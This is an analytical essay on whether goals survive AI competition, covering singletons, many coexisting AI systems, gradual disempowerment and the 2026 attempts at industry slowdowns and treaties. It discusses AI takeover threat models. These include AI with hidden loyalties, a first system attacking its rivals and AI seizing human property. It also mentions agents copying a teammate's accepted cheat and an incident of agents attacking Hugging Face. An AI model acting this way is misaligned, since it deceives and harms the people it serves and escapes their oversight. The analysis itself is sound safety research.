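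Some researchers doubt that racing is even in the major powers' own interest. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and a colleague, argues that supporters of racing underestimate the risks, overestimate what the winner would gain and neglect the alternatives. If so, a government that races because it thinks it has no choice may be giving up its caution for a prize worth less than it believes.

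A project can also keep its official goals while someone inside takes control. *Here Are The Pathways* lists several ways that AI could help someone establish a totalitarian regime. One is a secret loyalty, where an AI has a hidden goal of serving a particular person or group, which auditors could look for. Another is successfully aligning an AI to bad values, a danger that better alignment methods would make worse.

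### Rivals inside the regime

A world government would still contain ministries, companies, regions and AI systems that competed for money and influence. Those that cared most about growth might gain power within it, as the most ruthless countries might have before it existed. Bostrom accepts that a singleton would have to control this internal competition. His proposed tax would help only if the groups that paid it never became strong enough to repeal it.

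The agency that enforces the rules is a particular danger, because it has to be stronger than any group that might break them. The original AGI could audit it, but an audit would protect people only if someone could act on a bad result. Nobody could do that if the agency controlled the stored copies and all the robots.

Distance would make space colonies harder to control. Bostrom suggests giving every colony a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws, including a law that its descendants must have the same desire. He adds that the singleton could postpone settling space until it had the technology to make this reliable. A singleton could wait because, unlike a government racing to claim other star systems, it would not risk losing them to a rival.

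### Good goals from the beginning

Ordinary societies sometimes correct bad goals as well as lose good ones. Suppose a society with bad goals has a 1% chance each year of correcting them. Its chance of doing so within 100 years is about 63%. A perfect method for preserving goals would reduce that chance to zero. A dominant power would therefore need much better evidence that its goals were good than a government that later voters or foreign rivals could replace.

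A constitution could set out a procedure for changing itself. MacAskill's discussion of how values could last includes sets of values that contain a recipe for their own revision. A regime might, for example, protect free debate and allow amendments after long deliberation. This would make early mistakes less serious, but a faction could use the same procedure to change the constitution in its own favour. The designers would have to allow good changes without making bad ones easy, before knowing which changes later generations would want.

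### How long must the goals last?

Small yearly risks matter much more for a permanent regime than for a short project. The table shows the chance that a power keeps its goals if the risk of losing them is the same every year.

| Yearly risk of losing its goals | 1 year | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
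| 0.01% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A regime with a 1% risk of losing its goals each year will probably lose them within a century, though a one-year project with the same yearly risk is quite safe. To have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, a regime would need a yearly risk of about one in ten million, and no human institution has a record that could justify expecting a risk that low.

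However, the risk might fall over time. MacAskill describes a world government that can make itself secure for 10 years, uses those years to secure the next 20, and then uses those to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the yearly risk began at 1% and halved every 10 years, the regime would have about an 82% chance of keeping its goals forever. About half of the total risk would come in the first decade, so the regime's early decisions would matter most.

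A regime can get better at keeping power without getting better at keeping its goals. Its leaders could become steadily safer from rebellion while forgetting why they wanted to rule. The 82% figure applies only if they spend part of each period checking their goals as well as defending their positions.

### The dangers of suppressing competitors

Carlsmith reluctantly supports limits on power-maximising values, which might include controls on having children, inventing new technology, building weapons or settling space. He compares these limits to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him. A power that stops every possible challenger while the challenger is still weak will also stop many that would have done no harm, and some that would have ruled better.

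People who support strong central control tend to imagine their favourite version of it. Carlsmith warns that even if they avoid tyranny, the result may resemble an old guild that keeps newcomers out and slowly becomes incompetent. He also doubts that any authority could find and control every kind of selection, since it can act on individuals, organisations and ideas at once.

Bostrom answers that a singleton could interfere very little. It would not have to eliminate every agent that cared only about growth, because many of these would be harmless and some would be useful. It could allow experiments and step in only when one threatened its constitution. This would be much better than a frozen society, but the rulers would decide what counted as a threat, and they might treat any movement that could vote them out as one.

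Limits on competition could also leave a civilisation weak if it met an alien one that had no such limits. Carlsmith accepts that the civilisation with limits would probably lose, but he guesses that life is so rare that no other civilisation is close enough to matter.

### Would a power without rivals decay?

Competition exposes incompetent leaders and bad ideas, so a power without rivals might keep both. The most powerful countries today are not the ones that control their citizens most strictly, which suggests that too much emphasis on stability weakens a society.

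Unlike those countries, a singleton would have no rivals, so it could waste half its resources without losing any territory, just as a monopoly can survive for years with poor service. MacAskill adds that advanced AI would help rulers predict crises and avoid mistakes. If people eventually discovered every important technology, no new invention could upset the regime either. Inefficiency would threaten the regime only if the regime could no longer control its own parts.

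Decay in moral judgment may be more serious. MacAskill notes that moral progress often depends on open debate, in which people have to defend their views against opposing arguments. A dictator could ignore such arguments. A regime could therefore stay rich, stable and faithful to its founders without ever discovering that the founders were wrong. A democratic world government could avoid this by protecting its critics, but they would have no foreign country to flee to.

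### Applying the test

For a pivotal act to work, the goals of the team and its AI must stay stable throughout the race and the act itself. The team must then give up its extraordinary power, and the people who use the time the act provides must still want to make AI safe. The act stops competition only while its effects last, so good goals may have to survive competition again later. Rivals do not have to share the team's values, but they have a strong reason to stop the team if they do not trust it.

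A singleton, or single dominant power, requires far more stability, because the regime, its AI enforcers and all their successors must keep good goals for as long as it rules. It removes competition between powers but must always manage competition among its own parts. A conqueror could impose a singleton on people whose values never converged. Forming one peacefully would require enough agreement for governments to give up their independence. They would have to settle the terms carefully, because a country that later regretted joining might be unable to leave.

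## Can many powerful AI systems coexist without human goals being lost?

If many AI systems could share power safely, no government would have to surrender its independence to a single ruler. Supporters of coexistence expect AI systems to trade, bargain and compete much as people and countries do now. They have different ideas about what would keep human goals alive in such a world:

- Delegation gives every person or group a faithful AI system that gathers money and influence for them.
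- Mutual checking accepts that some AI systems will have bad goals and relies on the others to stop them.
- Evolved cooperation relies on competition itself to produce values that people would recognise, such as fairness and friendship, even if nobody preserves human values on purpose.

### A delegate for everyone

A delegate would follow the same plan as the leisure-loving agent described earlier, reinvesting everything while the contest lasted and serving its owner's values afterwards. The strategy-stealing assumption supports this plan.

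This use of AI requires more goal stability than any other. The delegate might redesign itself hundreds of times before its owner receives anything, and if its goals fail in any one of those redesigns, the owner loses everything. An owner who instead took some benefit every year would still have had 29 good years if the delegate's goals failed in the thirtieth.

Knowing when to stop is also hard. Suppose that in each generation a delegate doubles its wealth but has a 1% chance of losing its goals. Waiting one more generation always looks worthwhile, because it multiplies the expected payout by 1.98. But after 300 generations, the owner has only about a 5% chance of still having a loyal delegate, and an owner who waits forever gets nothing. Competition makes stopping even harder, unless a defensive advantage protects what the delegate already has.

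### Separating deliberation from competition

The goals of the people who own AI systems can change too, because people who spend decades trying to win may come to want whatever helps them win. To prevent this, Christiano has proposed that rivals could agree to pause their competition while they work out what they really want. They would have to stop economic growth as well as fighting, since growth could give one of them an advantage later. Christiano thinks such an agreement is too ambitious to rely on.

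Instead, Alice and Bob could let AI delegates earn money, fight and keep them safe while they think and talk at their own pace. Once they knew what they wanted, they would tell the delegates how to use the influence gathered on their behalf. If the delegates shielded them well enough, who had been winning in the meantime would hardly affect their conclusions. Christiano pictures a community of recognisable human beings who argue, raise children and change slowly. He guesses that people might need ten years or even a generation, though he admits they might not get that long.

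Christiano accepts that the separation would be imperfect. People think better when they talk to others, but every conversation gives the other side a chance to manipulate them. Alice and Bob might also promise to treat each other well while neither knows who will win, but if their delegates settle the contest before they finish talking, the winner has much less reason to promise anything. The contest could also become so strange that a delegate could no longer predict what its owner would want. It would then have to guess or bring its owner back into the competition.

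Wei Dai raised the more basic objection that people may deliberate as well as they do only because they compete. Modern standards of evidence came largely from the European Enlightenment, and they spread through conquest or because other countries adopted them to keep up. People also study and argue partly to win status, jobs and allies. If AI systems did all the competing, those motives might weaken, and standards of reasoning could drift as aimlessly as clothing fashions.

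Christiano agreed that competition is a useful check on people's thinking and that losing it is scary, but he saw little evidence that societies would backslide permanently. Dai guessed that bad deliberation would cost well over half of the future's potential value, while Christiano guessed about 20%. Half of Christiano's 20% came from mistakes that the wisest living people could avoid, and he thought competition might prevent perhaps half of those. On his figures, then, competition would save about 5% of the future's potential value, which is a modest benefit if it also threatens to change what people want.

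Neither set of numbers rests on much evidence, but Dai's objection shows that loyal delegates would not be enough, because the owners' own values could still get worse while they deliberated. Christiano was most worried that people would lock in a poor conclusion, for example by asking their AI systems to protect a belief from all future argument. He favoured restricting some such commitments.

Delegation therefore requires every delegate and its successors to keep stable goals until the owners have finished thinking and the delegates have finished spending. Ten years is short for a human community, but delegates that replaced themselves every month would go through 120 generations in that time. Delegation does not reduce competition. Its main advantage is that it allows the owners to want quite different things.

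### How many aligned systems are enough?

AI systems can still keep one another in check when some of them are misaligned. In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether people would be safer with one superintelligence or many. They suppose that each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one system defeats all the others, people have a 10% chance of an aligned ruler. If a large population survives, about a tenth of the systems will be aligned and can advocate for humanity. People might also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small countries do. They tentatively conclude that many systems would be safer.

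Their conclusion depends on how many aligned systems people need to survive. Suppose there are 100 equally powerful systems, and each has a 10% chance of being aligned, independently of the others. If people need at least five aligned systems, their chance of survival is about 98%. If they need at least 20, it is only about 0.2%, far below the 10% chance they would have with a single ruling system. With many systems, the aligned share will almost certainly be close to 10%, so having many helps only if that share is enough for people to survive.

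The systems may not be independent either. If all 100 are copies of one model, they will probably be aligned or misaligned together, and people are back to a 10% chance of having aligned AI. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also warn that the systems might fight long wars in which people die as bystanders. They accept that if such wars were likely enough, gambling on a single ruler could be safer.

There may not be many systems for long. In their model, the first powerful system attacks every potential rival as soon as it can. It wins if

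attack time < lag time + defence time,

where the lag is how far the second system's development trails the first's. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes three, and the second system is 15 days behind. The defence will be ready on day 18, so both systems survive. If the second system is 60 days behind, it will arrive a month too late. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give the example of someone who expects a lag of months but attacks and defences that take only days. On that person's estimates, the chance that one system ends up alone is at least 92%.

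The model leaves out the possibility that weaker systems unite against a stronger one, which is a reason for hope. In a December 2025 talk, Millidge pointed out that a system more powerful than any other is not necessarily more powerful than all the others combined. A system that wanted to turn the world into paperclips would give the others a strong reason to band together against it. Millidge adds that they need not share the same values to do this. For example, systems that serve a farmer, a bank and a church may disagree about most things but all oppose a plague.

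Such a coalition works only if its members notice the danger and act on it. They may share blind spots, like AI systems that check one another's successors. They may also prefer to join in, as many agents did in Vaid's experiments when they copied a teammate's cheat that had been accepted.

Mutual checking can work even if individual systems' goals change, but the aligned share of the population must stay above the critical level for as long as the other systems could do serious harm. In the earlier example, aligned systems began with 99% of the population and self-directed ones grew 2% faster in each generation. The aligned share would fall to 20% after about 302 generations and to 5% after about 381, so lowering the critical level from 20% to 5% would add only about 79 generations. The aligned majority could stop the others from growing while it was still strong, but it would have to act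 against systems that had not yet attacked anyone.

### Institutions that no longer need people

People might lose control of the future even if delegates stay loyal and coalitions stop every attack. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. Voting, buying and complaining are effective largely because institutions also depend on human work and cooperation, and AI could remove that dependence.

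The economy would probably change first. Companies pay wages because they need workers, and they make what people want because workers spend their wages. If AI systems do the work more cheaply, wages fall and people have less to spend. Companies then gain more by selling to one another, to governments and to the owners of AI. Managers also hand over decisions to AI, because companies that wait for human approval lose business to faster competitors.

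Dafoe also warned that governments might stop needing people. A state funded by oil can neglect its citizens because it does not need their taxes, and AI could put many more states in that position. If nine tenths of a government's revenue came from automated companies, a general strike might cost it no more than the remaining tenth. If machines also did the policing, the government would have less reason to fear a revolt.

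Culture has depended on people even more, since an idea could spread only if somebody found it worth repeating. AI systems can now write, recommend and discuss ideas themselves. An idea might spread because AI systems keep passing it on, or because it exploits some human weakness, even if it makes people's lives worse.

Each of these changes can speed up the others. Wealthy automated companies can pay for lobbying and for media that make automation seem natural. Governments then relax the rules that protected human jobs, and the companies become even wealthier.

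This can happen even if every AI system does what it is told. A company's AI raises profits because its directors asked it to, and a ministry's AI raises revenue because its minister did. The directors and the minister might regret where the economy is heading, but each would fall behind by acting alone, so competition suppresses their goals without changing them. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, puts the chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70–80%, according to Wilbin's summary of an interview with him. This is a personal estimate, but it shows how little some researchers expect obedient AI to solve the problem.

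Owning property might protect people after their work loses its value. In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have few skills to offer, so they mostly want neighbours who obey the law. If robots used the same property law with each other and with people, they would have a reason to keep that law, and people could live well on their investments.

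People in such a world could become rich and still lose almost all their influence. Suppose they start with 99% of all property and their holdings double every ten years, while AI-owned property doubles every year. After 20 years people would be four times as rich, but their share would have fallen to about 0.04%. Keeping even that would depend on laws they would by then have little power to defend. AI systems could also enforce strict property rights among themselves but deny them to humans, as many human societies have done to outsiders.

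Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that stories like these leave out conflict. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, each change reinforces the next and meets no resistance. But people respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to take out their money. People who expect AI to make them powerless may strike, vote for bans or break up companies long before they lose power. Jedlička calls a sudden upheaval of this kind a social singularity. It might come before any machine could take over, and might be violent.

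The objection is a good reason to doubt that people would lose power smoothly, and it also suggests when they should act. Strikes and protests work best while the economy and the army still need people. If the public waits until the damage is obvious, its strongest means of resistance may already be gone. Resistance in one country may also do little if rival countries keep automating.

### Would rivalry between states protect citizens?

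Rivalry between states might give governments a reason to treat people well, as it sometimes did in the industrial era. Researchers disagreed about this at a workshop in July 2025. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist, presented joint work with Dafoe on cases in which technological competition pushed states to reduce protections for their own citizens. In this form of value erosion, states that treat people badly can displace the others or force them to change if competition is harsh enough.

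Liam Patell of the research organisation GovAI replied directly using evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when successful ones become more common. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* reports his conclusion that stable outcomes that preserve citizens' welfare can exist under certain conditions. The *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* gives the condition as a world with only two competing states.

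The number of states could matter. Suppose two states each spend a tenth of their output on public services. If one cuts its services to build more weapons, the other notices and does the same. Both populations are then worse off and neither state is ahead, so two governments that foresee this may leave their services alone. With 20 states, it is harder to watch everyone, and a government may hope that few of the others will respond.

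Patell's result weakens the claim that competition must erode welfare, but it has two limits. States may never reach a stable outcome, even if one exists. In the two-state example, the threat also works only if both governments want to keep their public services. A government that no longer needed or cared about its citizens would not mind if both sides made cuts. Rivalry could therefore preserve citizens' welfare only while something else made governments value it.

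Duvenaud, who helped organise the workshop, said afterwards that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible way for human interests to survive the arrival of AGI.

### Could competition produce good values?

Millidge, by contrast, argues that competition need not remove every value except the desire to grow, because life has always competed harshly and has still produced enormous variety. Plankton all live on sunlight in much the same water, yet no single species has replaced the rest. An organism that spends its energy on one ability has less for others, and every new species creates opportunities for further species. When one species becomes very common, others also gain by specialising against it.

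Human values came from the same process. Friends help one another survive bad times. Anger makes people willing to punish cheats, and even envy can stop one member of a group from becoming too powerful. Later generations turned these feelings into ideas such as duty, justice and piety, which help larger groups cooperate. Millidge thinks liberalism spread partly because it let people with different beliefs work together instead of fighting.

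Repetition is central to this argument. Suppose two agents each gain 3 points in every round in which both cooperate. An agent that cheats a cooperative partner gains 5 once, but the partner never cooperates again, and the cheat then gets 1 point a round. If w is the chance of another round, honesty pays when

3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w),

which means that w must be at least one half. Agents that expect to keep meeting have a selfish reason to be honest, and over time evolution can turn this reason into a feeling that cheating is wrong.

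Millidge gives six conditions for competition to produce values like these. He doubts that AI systems will meet all of them.

| Condition | How it supports cooperative values | How AI systems may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Coalitions can restrain any one member | One system may be far stronger than the others |
| Dealings that benefit both sides | Trade pays better than fighting | A system that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staplers have little to trade |
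| Cheating and deception that agents must work to prevent | Honour and justice help groups punish cheats | Systems that can read one another's minds may not need these values |
| Memory and reputation | Agents behave well because others will remember | AI systems should remember much better than people |
| Good communication | Agents can negotiate and make plans together | AI systems may share thoughts directly, or even merge |
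| Limited computing power | Agents follow simple rules such as "do not steal" | AI systems may calculate exactly when stealing pays |

Some of these differences would make cooperation easier. Systems with perfect memories and transparent minds might almost never cheat one another. But Millidge notes that this world could have much less of what people mean by values. An agent that is honest only because it has calculated that honesty benefits it could stop being honest when the calculation changes.

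Very good cooperation could also end coexistence. Millidge argues that ancient empires stopped growing largely because a pharaoh could not trust distant generals and tax collectors. An AI system could send copies of itself instead. Separate minds might then join into "super-minds", much as single cells once joined to form animals. Millidge accepts that this may always end in a singleton. He hopes it would be decent, because minds would join only if it offered values they could share. It would still have to stop its parts from pursuing their own growth, which he compares to preventing cancer.

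His evidence is weaker than it appears. Competition did produce kindness in humans, but people could only ask this question in a world where competition had produced someone like them, so this one example can't show how often that happens. Critics of the talk also objected that evolution could have made humans cooperate through quite different feelings, and that AI systems could do well without any recognisable affection or play.

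Evolved cooperation requires the conditions that support it to last, even if everyone's present goals change. If one system pulls far ahead, or computing becomes cheap enough for systems to calculate the consequences of every betrayal, the pressure that produced good values could start to remove them. People cannot rely on competition to maintain those conditions, because each competitor gains by becoming more powerful than the rest. This version also depends most heavily on value convergence, since people have to hope that AI systems will develop values close to their own.

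### Many values, or changing ones

Francis Heylighen, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, thinks intelligence makes a single ruthless goal unlikely. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, no agent can examine every possible plan. A chess player with about 30 possible moves in each of 60 turns would have to consider roughly 4 × 10^88 sequences. Real situations are far more open than chess, so an intelligent agent needs many different values to decide what deserves attention. Heylighen sees the frequent conflicts between these values as an advantage, because each value keeps the agent from taking the others to extremes. He expects people and AI systems to form a "Global Brain", a worldwide network whose members make up for one another's weaknesses.

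Chess programs also give reason to doubt the argument. They play far better than any human with the single goal of winning, and they learned which moves are worth examining without acquiring any other goal. Having many values does not guarantee having good ones. A company may value growth, its reputation and its staff and still poison a river. A mix of values protects people only if it includes concern for them and gives that concern enough weight.

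Hanson accepts that values will change and is much less alarmed by it. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he argues that people should leave their artificial descendants free to adapt and choose what they become. Elsewhere he points out that competition has shaped life for four billion years, and in his view most creatures with brains have had lives worth living. He imagines descendants who communicate by text instead of speech and lose interest in music. He would not call that a terrible future, and he certainly would not risk creating an all-powerful AI to prevent it.

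He also thinks critics of AI apply a double standard. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, he argues that anyone who fears AI systems because their values may change should also fear human descendants, whose values will change too. He answers the objection that AI may change faster by saying that human culture also changes quickly, and that the number of events matters more than the number of years.

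Many people will agree with Hanson about music, but his view of where the process ends is harder to accept. He predicts that continued competition will produce descendants who value reproduction for its own sake, and that their values will then have no need to change further. Such descendants sound a lot like Carlsmith's power-maximisers. Hanson's comparison with human descendants can also support the opposite conclusion, because if ordinary human change would also end in a world without anything worth having, people have a reason to guide that change too.

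Hanson has a serious reason to resist too much control. He regards competition as the only reliable cure so far for decay in large systems. In an interview on the podcast The Trajectory, he warned that humanity is losing its ability to adapt and that a more adaptive successor may replace today's civilisation. If he is right, a society that avoids competition to protect its values could still lose them later.

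### Agreement that leaves people out

AI systems with very different goals might still converge on honesty, property rights and peaceful trade, which could prevent wars that would kill people as bystanders. But agents agree on such rules because they gain from one another, and people may have little to offer AI systems. Humans, for example, cooperate with one another on a vast scale but farm billions of animals that have no part in the agreement. One critic of Millidge's talk similarly argued that corporations can trust one another and keep contracts, but that a world containing only corporations would be dead.

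The earlier calculation changes sharply when one side is weak. Suppose an AI system gains 0.1 points a round by trading with people, and could gain 5 points once by seizing what they own. Trading is then the better choice only if the chance of another round is at least 98%, compared with 50% between equals. If the seized property kept producing income for the AI, trading might not be worthwhile even if another round were certain.

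Richard Ngo, another speaker at the July workshop, proposed aiming for healthy relationships between unequal beings, like that between a parent and a child. This would address the difficulty directly, because a good parent does not need the child to be useful. However, parents evolved to care for children who carry their genes, and AI systems would have no such reason to care for humans. Developers would have to make them care, and that care would have to survive competition with systems that lacked it.

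If AI systems merged, the terms of the merger would matter a great deal. Millidge mentions work by Critch on combining agents' goals by giving each a weight. Suppose human goals have a weight of 1%. If every extra galaxy is worth as much to each side as the last, the merged system gets the highest total by giving all of them to the side with 99%. If each side values extra galaxies less the more it already has, people may do much better. When value rises with the logarithm of a side's share, the best division maximises

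0.01 ln x + 0.99 ln(1 − x),

where x is the human share, and people receive exactly 1%. One per cent of the reachable universe would be far more than anyone has today.

People's weight in such a bargain would probably depend on what they could contribute or withhold when the parties made it. They have most to bargain with while AI systems still depend on them for chips, electricity and legal permission to operate. An early agreement could therefore get people much better terms than a later one, but they would still need a way to make the AI systems and their successors keep it.

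## Do pauses, treaties and deterrence depend on stable goals?

Negotiated restraint is an attempt to reach an agreement while every party still has something to offer or withhold. Developers can slow down together, states can sign a treaty and inspect one another's data centres, or rivals can threaten to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. These arrangements only require that each party does better by holding back than by breaking away.

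### When is an agreement worth keeping?

Economists often describe such choices as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. For two AI developers, cooperating would mean keeping to an agreed pace, and defecting would mean racing. Three payoffs decide whether an agreement can last:

- T, the temptation, is what a developer gets in a round if it races while the other holds back.
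- R, the reward, is what each gets if both hold back.
- P, the punishment, is what each gets if both race.

A developer gets the most by racing while the other holds back (T), less if both hold back (R), less still if both race (P), and the least by holding back while the other races. In a single round, each therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does.

If the game repeats, each developer can threaten to race in every later round once the other breaks the agreement. Let δ be the weight a developer gives to the next round compared with the present one. It is below 1 if the developer is impatient or thinks the game might end. By the same reasoning as in the earlier example of honest and dishonest partners, holding back is at least as good as breaking away when R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which simplifies to

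δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs from that example (T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1), δ must be at least 0.5. If the payoff for breaking away rises to T = 9, δ must be at least 0.75. Two developers who weight the next round at 0.6 (δ = 0.6) would keep the agreement in the first case and break it in the second. Pressure can therefore end an agreement even if neither developer becomes greedier or less afraid of AI.

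Slow detection also raises the necessary δ. If one side can cheat for n rounds before the other notices, δ^n has to reach the same threshold. With T back at 5, a delay of four rounds raises the necessary δ from 0.5 to about 0.84.

The rival must also still be able to retaliate effectively after the cheating. If the first developer to build superintelligence could stop its rival from ever catching up, it might keep getting 5 in every round, and no value of δ below 1 would make holding back worthwhile. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds that fear of catastrophe may do little to restrain developers in such a race. A catastrophe would hit the winner and the loser alike, so fearing one gives neither a reason to prefer coming second.

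Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while the safe level of capability gradually rises. Under one pattern of behaviour, the leader advances a certain distance beyond the safe level, then pauses until the safe level or its rival catches up. Tied firms both pause if they are only a little beyond the safe level, but race if they are far beyond it. The threat of racing later can give them a reason to go slowly now. This suggests that restraint is easier to start early, though it is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden.

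### How much could developers gain by slowing down together?

The University of Chicago study, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), helps explain why companies might race to build AGI even if they would rather nobody built it. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. In the model, firms above a critical market size race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. The result mentioned earlier, that extra firms make the race riskier, assumes that the firms divide the same total resources.

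A firm can rationally race to build AGI even if it expects winning to leave it worse off. Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100 points, and otherwise the winner gains 100. The winner expects to lose 20 points, but a firm that stays out while a rival builds AGI expects to lose 60, so it does better by trying to win. All the firms would gain from a rule that stopped everyone, and they could want that rule without changing their goals.

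The study is a mathematical model, so it cannot show whether today's industry is above or below the critical size. Mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments by firms, and a cautious public competitor can each help, but only in some circumstances. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this makes AGI safer or more dangerous depends on the size of the market.

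In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), the economist Li Gan models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. With illustrative numbers, three racing developers get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they slow down together under a common rule that serves their joint interests, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%.

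The size of this benefit depends on Gan's assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of competition so that racing developers would spend half their computing power on capability research. The model therefore shows how much a common rule might achieve if developers raced this fast, but not that they will.

The rule would have to be very strict. Halving the share of computing power that goes to capability research extends the period only from 18 months to about 22, because computing power doubles every six months in the model. Gan's formula implies that extending it to 69 months would require limiting this research to less than a thousandth of computing power, which is close to a complete pause. The agreement that removes most of the danger would therefore create a strong temptation to cheat, because a developer that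 secretly stayed at full speed would finish more than four years before the others.

A weaker policy may leave much of the danger. When one developer in the model slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way. Requiring every developer to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. Complete openness would in theory do much better, because if every developer immediately published what it learned about making AI more capable, none could get ahead and all would choose the slower pace. But Gan accepts that real companies publish late, keep some findings private, and have foreign rivals who can read what they publish.

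### The attempts of 2026

Many people inside the leading AI companies have asked for a way to slow down together. In July 2026, 1,386 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The statement describes intense pressure on companies and countries not to slow down alone. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

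In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI was now speeding up its own development, and cited an incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments then try to include authoritarian states. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it for alignment. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators whether or not its rivals did.

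The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed with Amodei on the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). We would expect this if competition had suppressed their concern about safety without removing it. But public statements are easy to make, and companies that only wanted to look responsible could have made the same one.

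Connor Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as caught in a kind of prisoner's dilemma while both prepared to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars. AI stocks fell after the calls for a slowdown. In the formula's terms, investors were lowering the reward for restraint and raising the prize for breaking away.

Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued the companies, claiming that the leaders had illegally agreed to compete less, which would give customers less for their money. The subscribers did not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to the government regulating all the companies. Their concern is reasonable, because rivals could use a safety agreement to protect their profits. But if the subscribers win, companies acting without the government may be left with only unilateral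 restraint, which achieves much less in Gan's model.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to let companies discuss safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the companies didn't need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, and President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. A joint slowdown can therefore fail before it begins, even if every company wants it, because the government has to allow it.

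On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In the one-page document, they promise four layers of controls and audits, including outside evaluators (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei called the accord only "a start". Gan points out that it has no penalties and no limit on speed, so in the model it does not slow the race, although its audits could still make development safer.

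The Paris Call followed in November. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that six countries and ten companies signed, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026), so the absence of the two leading AI powers is important.

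Neither document required anyone to slow down, so signing is weak evidence that a company would keep a promise that went against its interests, and refusing to sign is equally weak evidence that it would not. Google and Meta, for example, had signed the White House accord six weeks earlier. The events of 2026 mainly show that it is hard to turn a shared wish for restraint into a binding rule.

### A treaty that both sides can check

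States could make a slowdown legal and force their own companies to obey it, but they would then have to trust other states. In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes him before disputing the usual picture of the race. If leaders believed that winning would probably mean losing control of AI, they would prefer mutual restraint (R) to victory (T) and would race only if they expected others to. Reliable inspections might be enough to reassure them.

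A treaty without inspections can fail because each side fears that others are working in secret. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls such treaties "toothless", partly because armed forces want some of the same capabilities that make AI dangerous. It proposes an idea it describes as speculative, in which AI systems would inspect code and commands inside a data centre and report only whether the centre was breaking the rules. Human inspectors might learn military or commercial secrets, which this kind of report could keep private.

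A treaty that limits research but not chips becomes easier to break the longer it lasts, so inspectors would also have to watch the supply of chips. If states paused research for five years but kept adding computing power at the rate in Gan's model, they would end with about a thousand times as much. Gan's equations imply that a developer returning to full speed would then need only about one month to make the progress that would have taken 18 months at the start, so inspections every six months would be far too infrequent.

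Amodei thinks that without China's cooperation, democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over it. If that lead were six months, they could not gain the extra year or two that he wants. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) objects that a country may lead in the best models but trail in robots, factories or energy, so a single figure for the lead is of little use to governments. A very large American lead might also frighten China into acting before it was too late.

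### Will later leaders still want it?

Payoffs depend on what the parties value as well as on their circumstances. A new president who cares more about national glory could raise T from 5 to 9 without any change in technology, and the agreement would break in the same way.

An agreement can survive some change in the parties' goals. If δ is 0.6, R is 3 and P is 1, the agreement holds as long as T is no more than 6. Leaders can therefore become somewhat more ambitious, or be succeeded by others with different plans for AI, without ending it. This is much less demanding than requiring an AI system to keep exactly the same goals through hundreds of redesigns.

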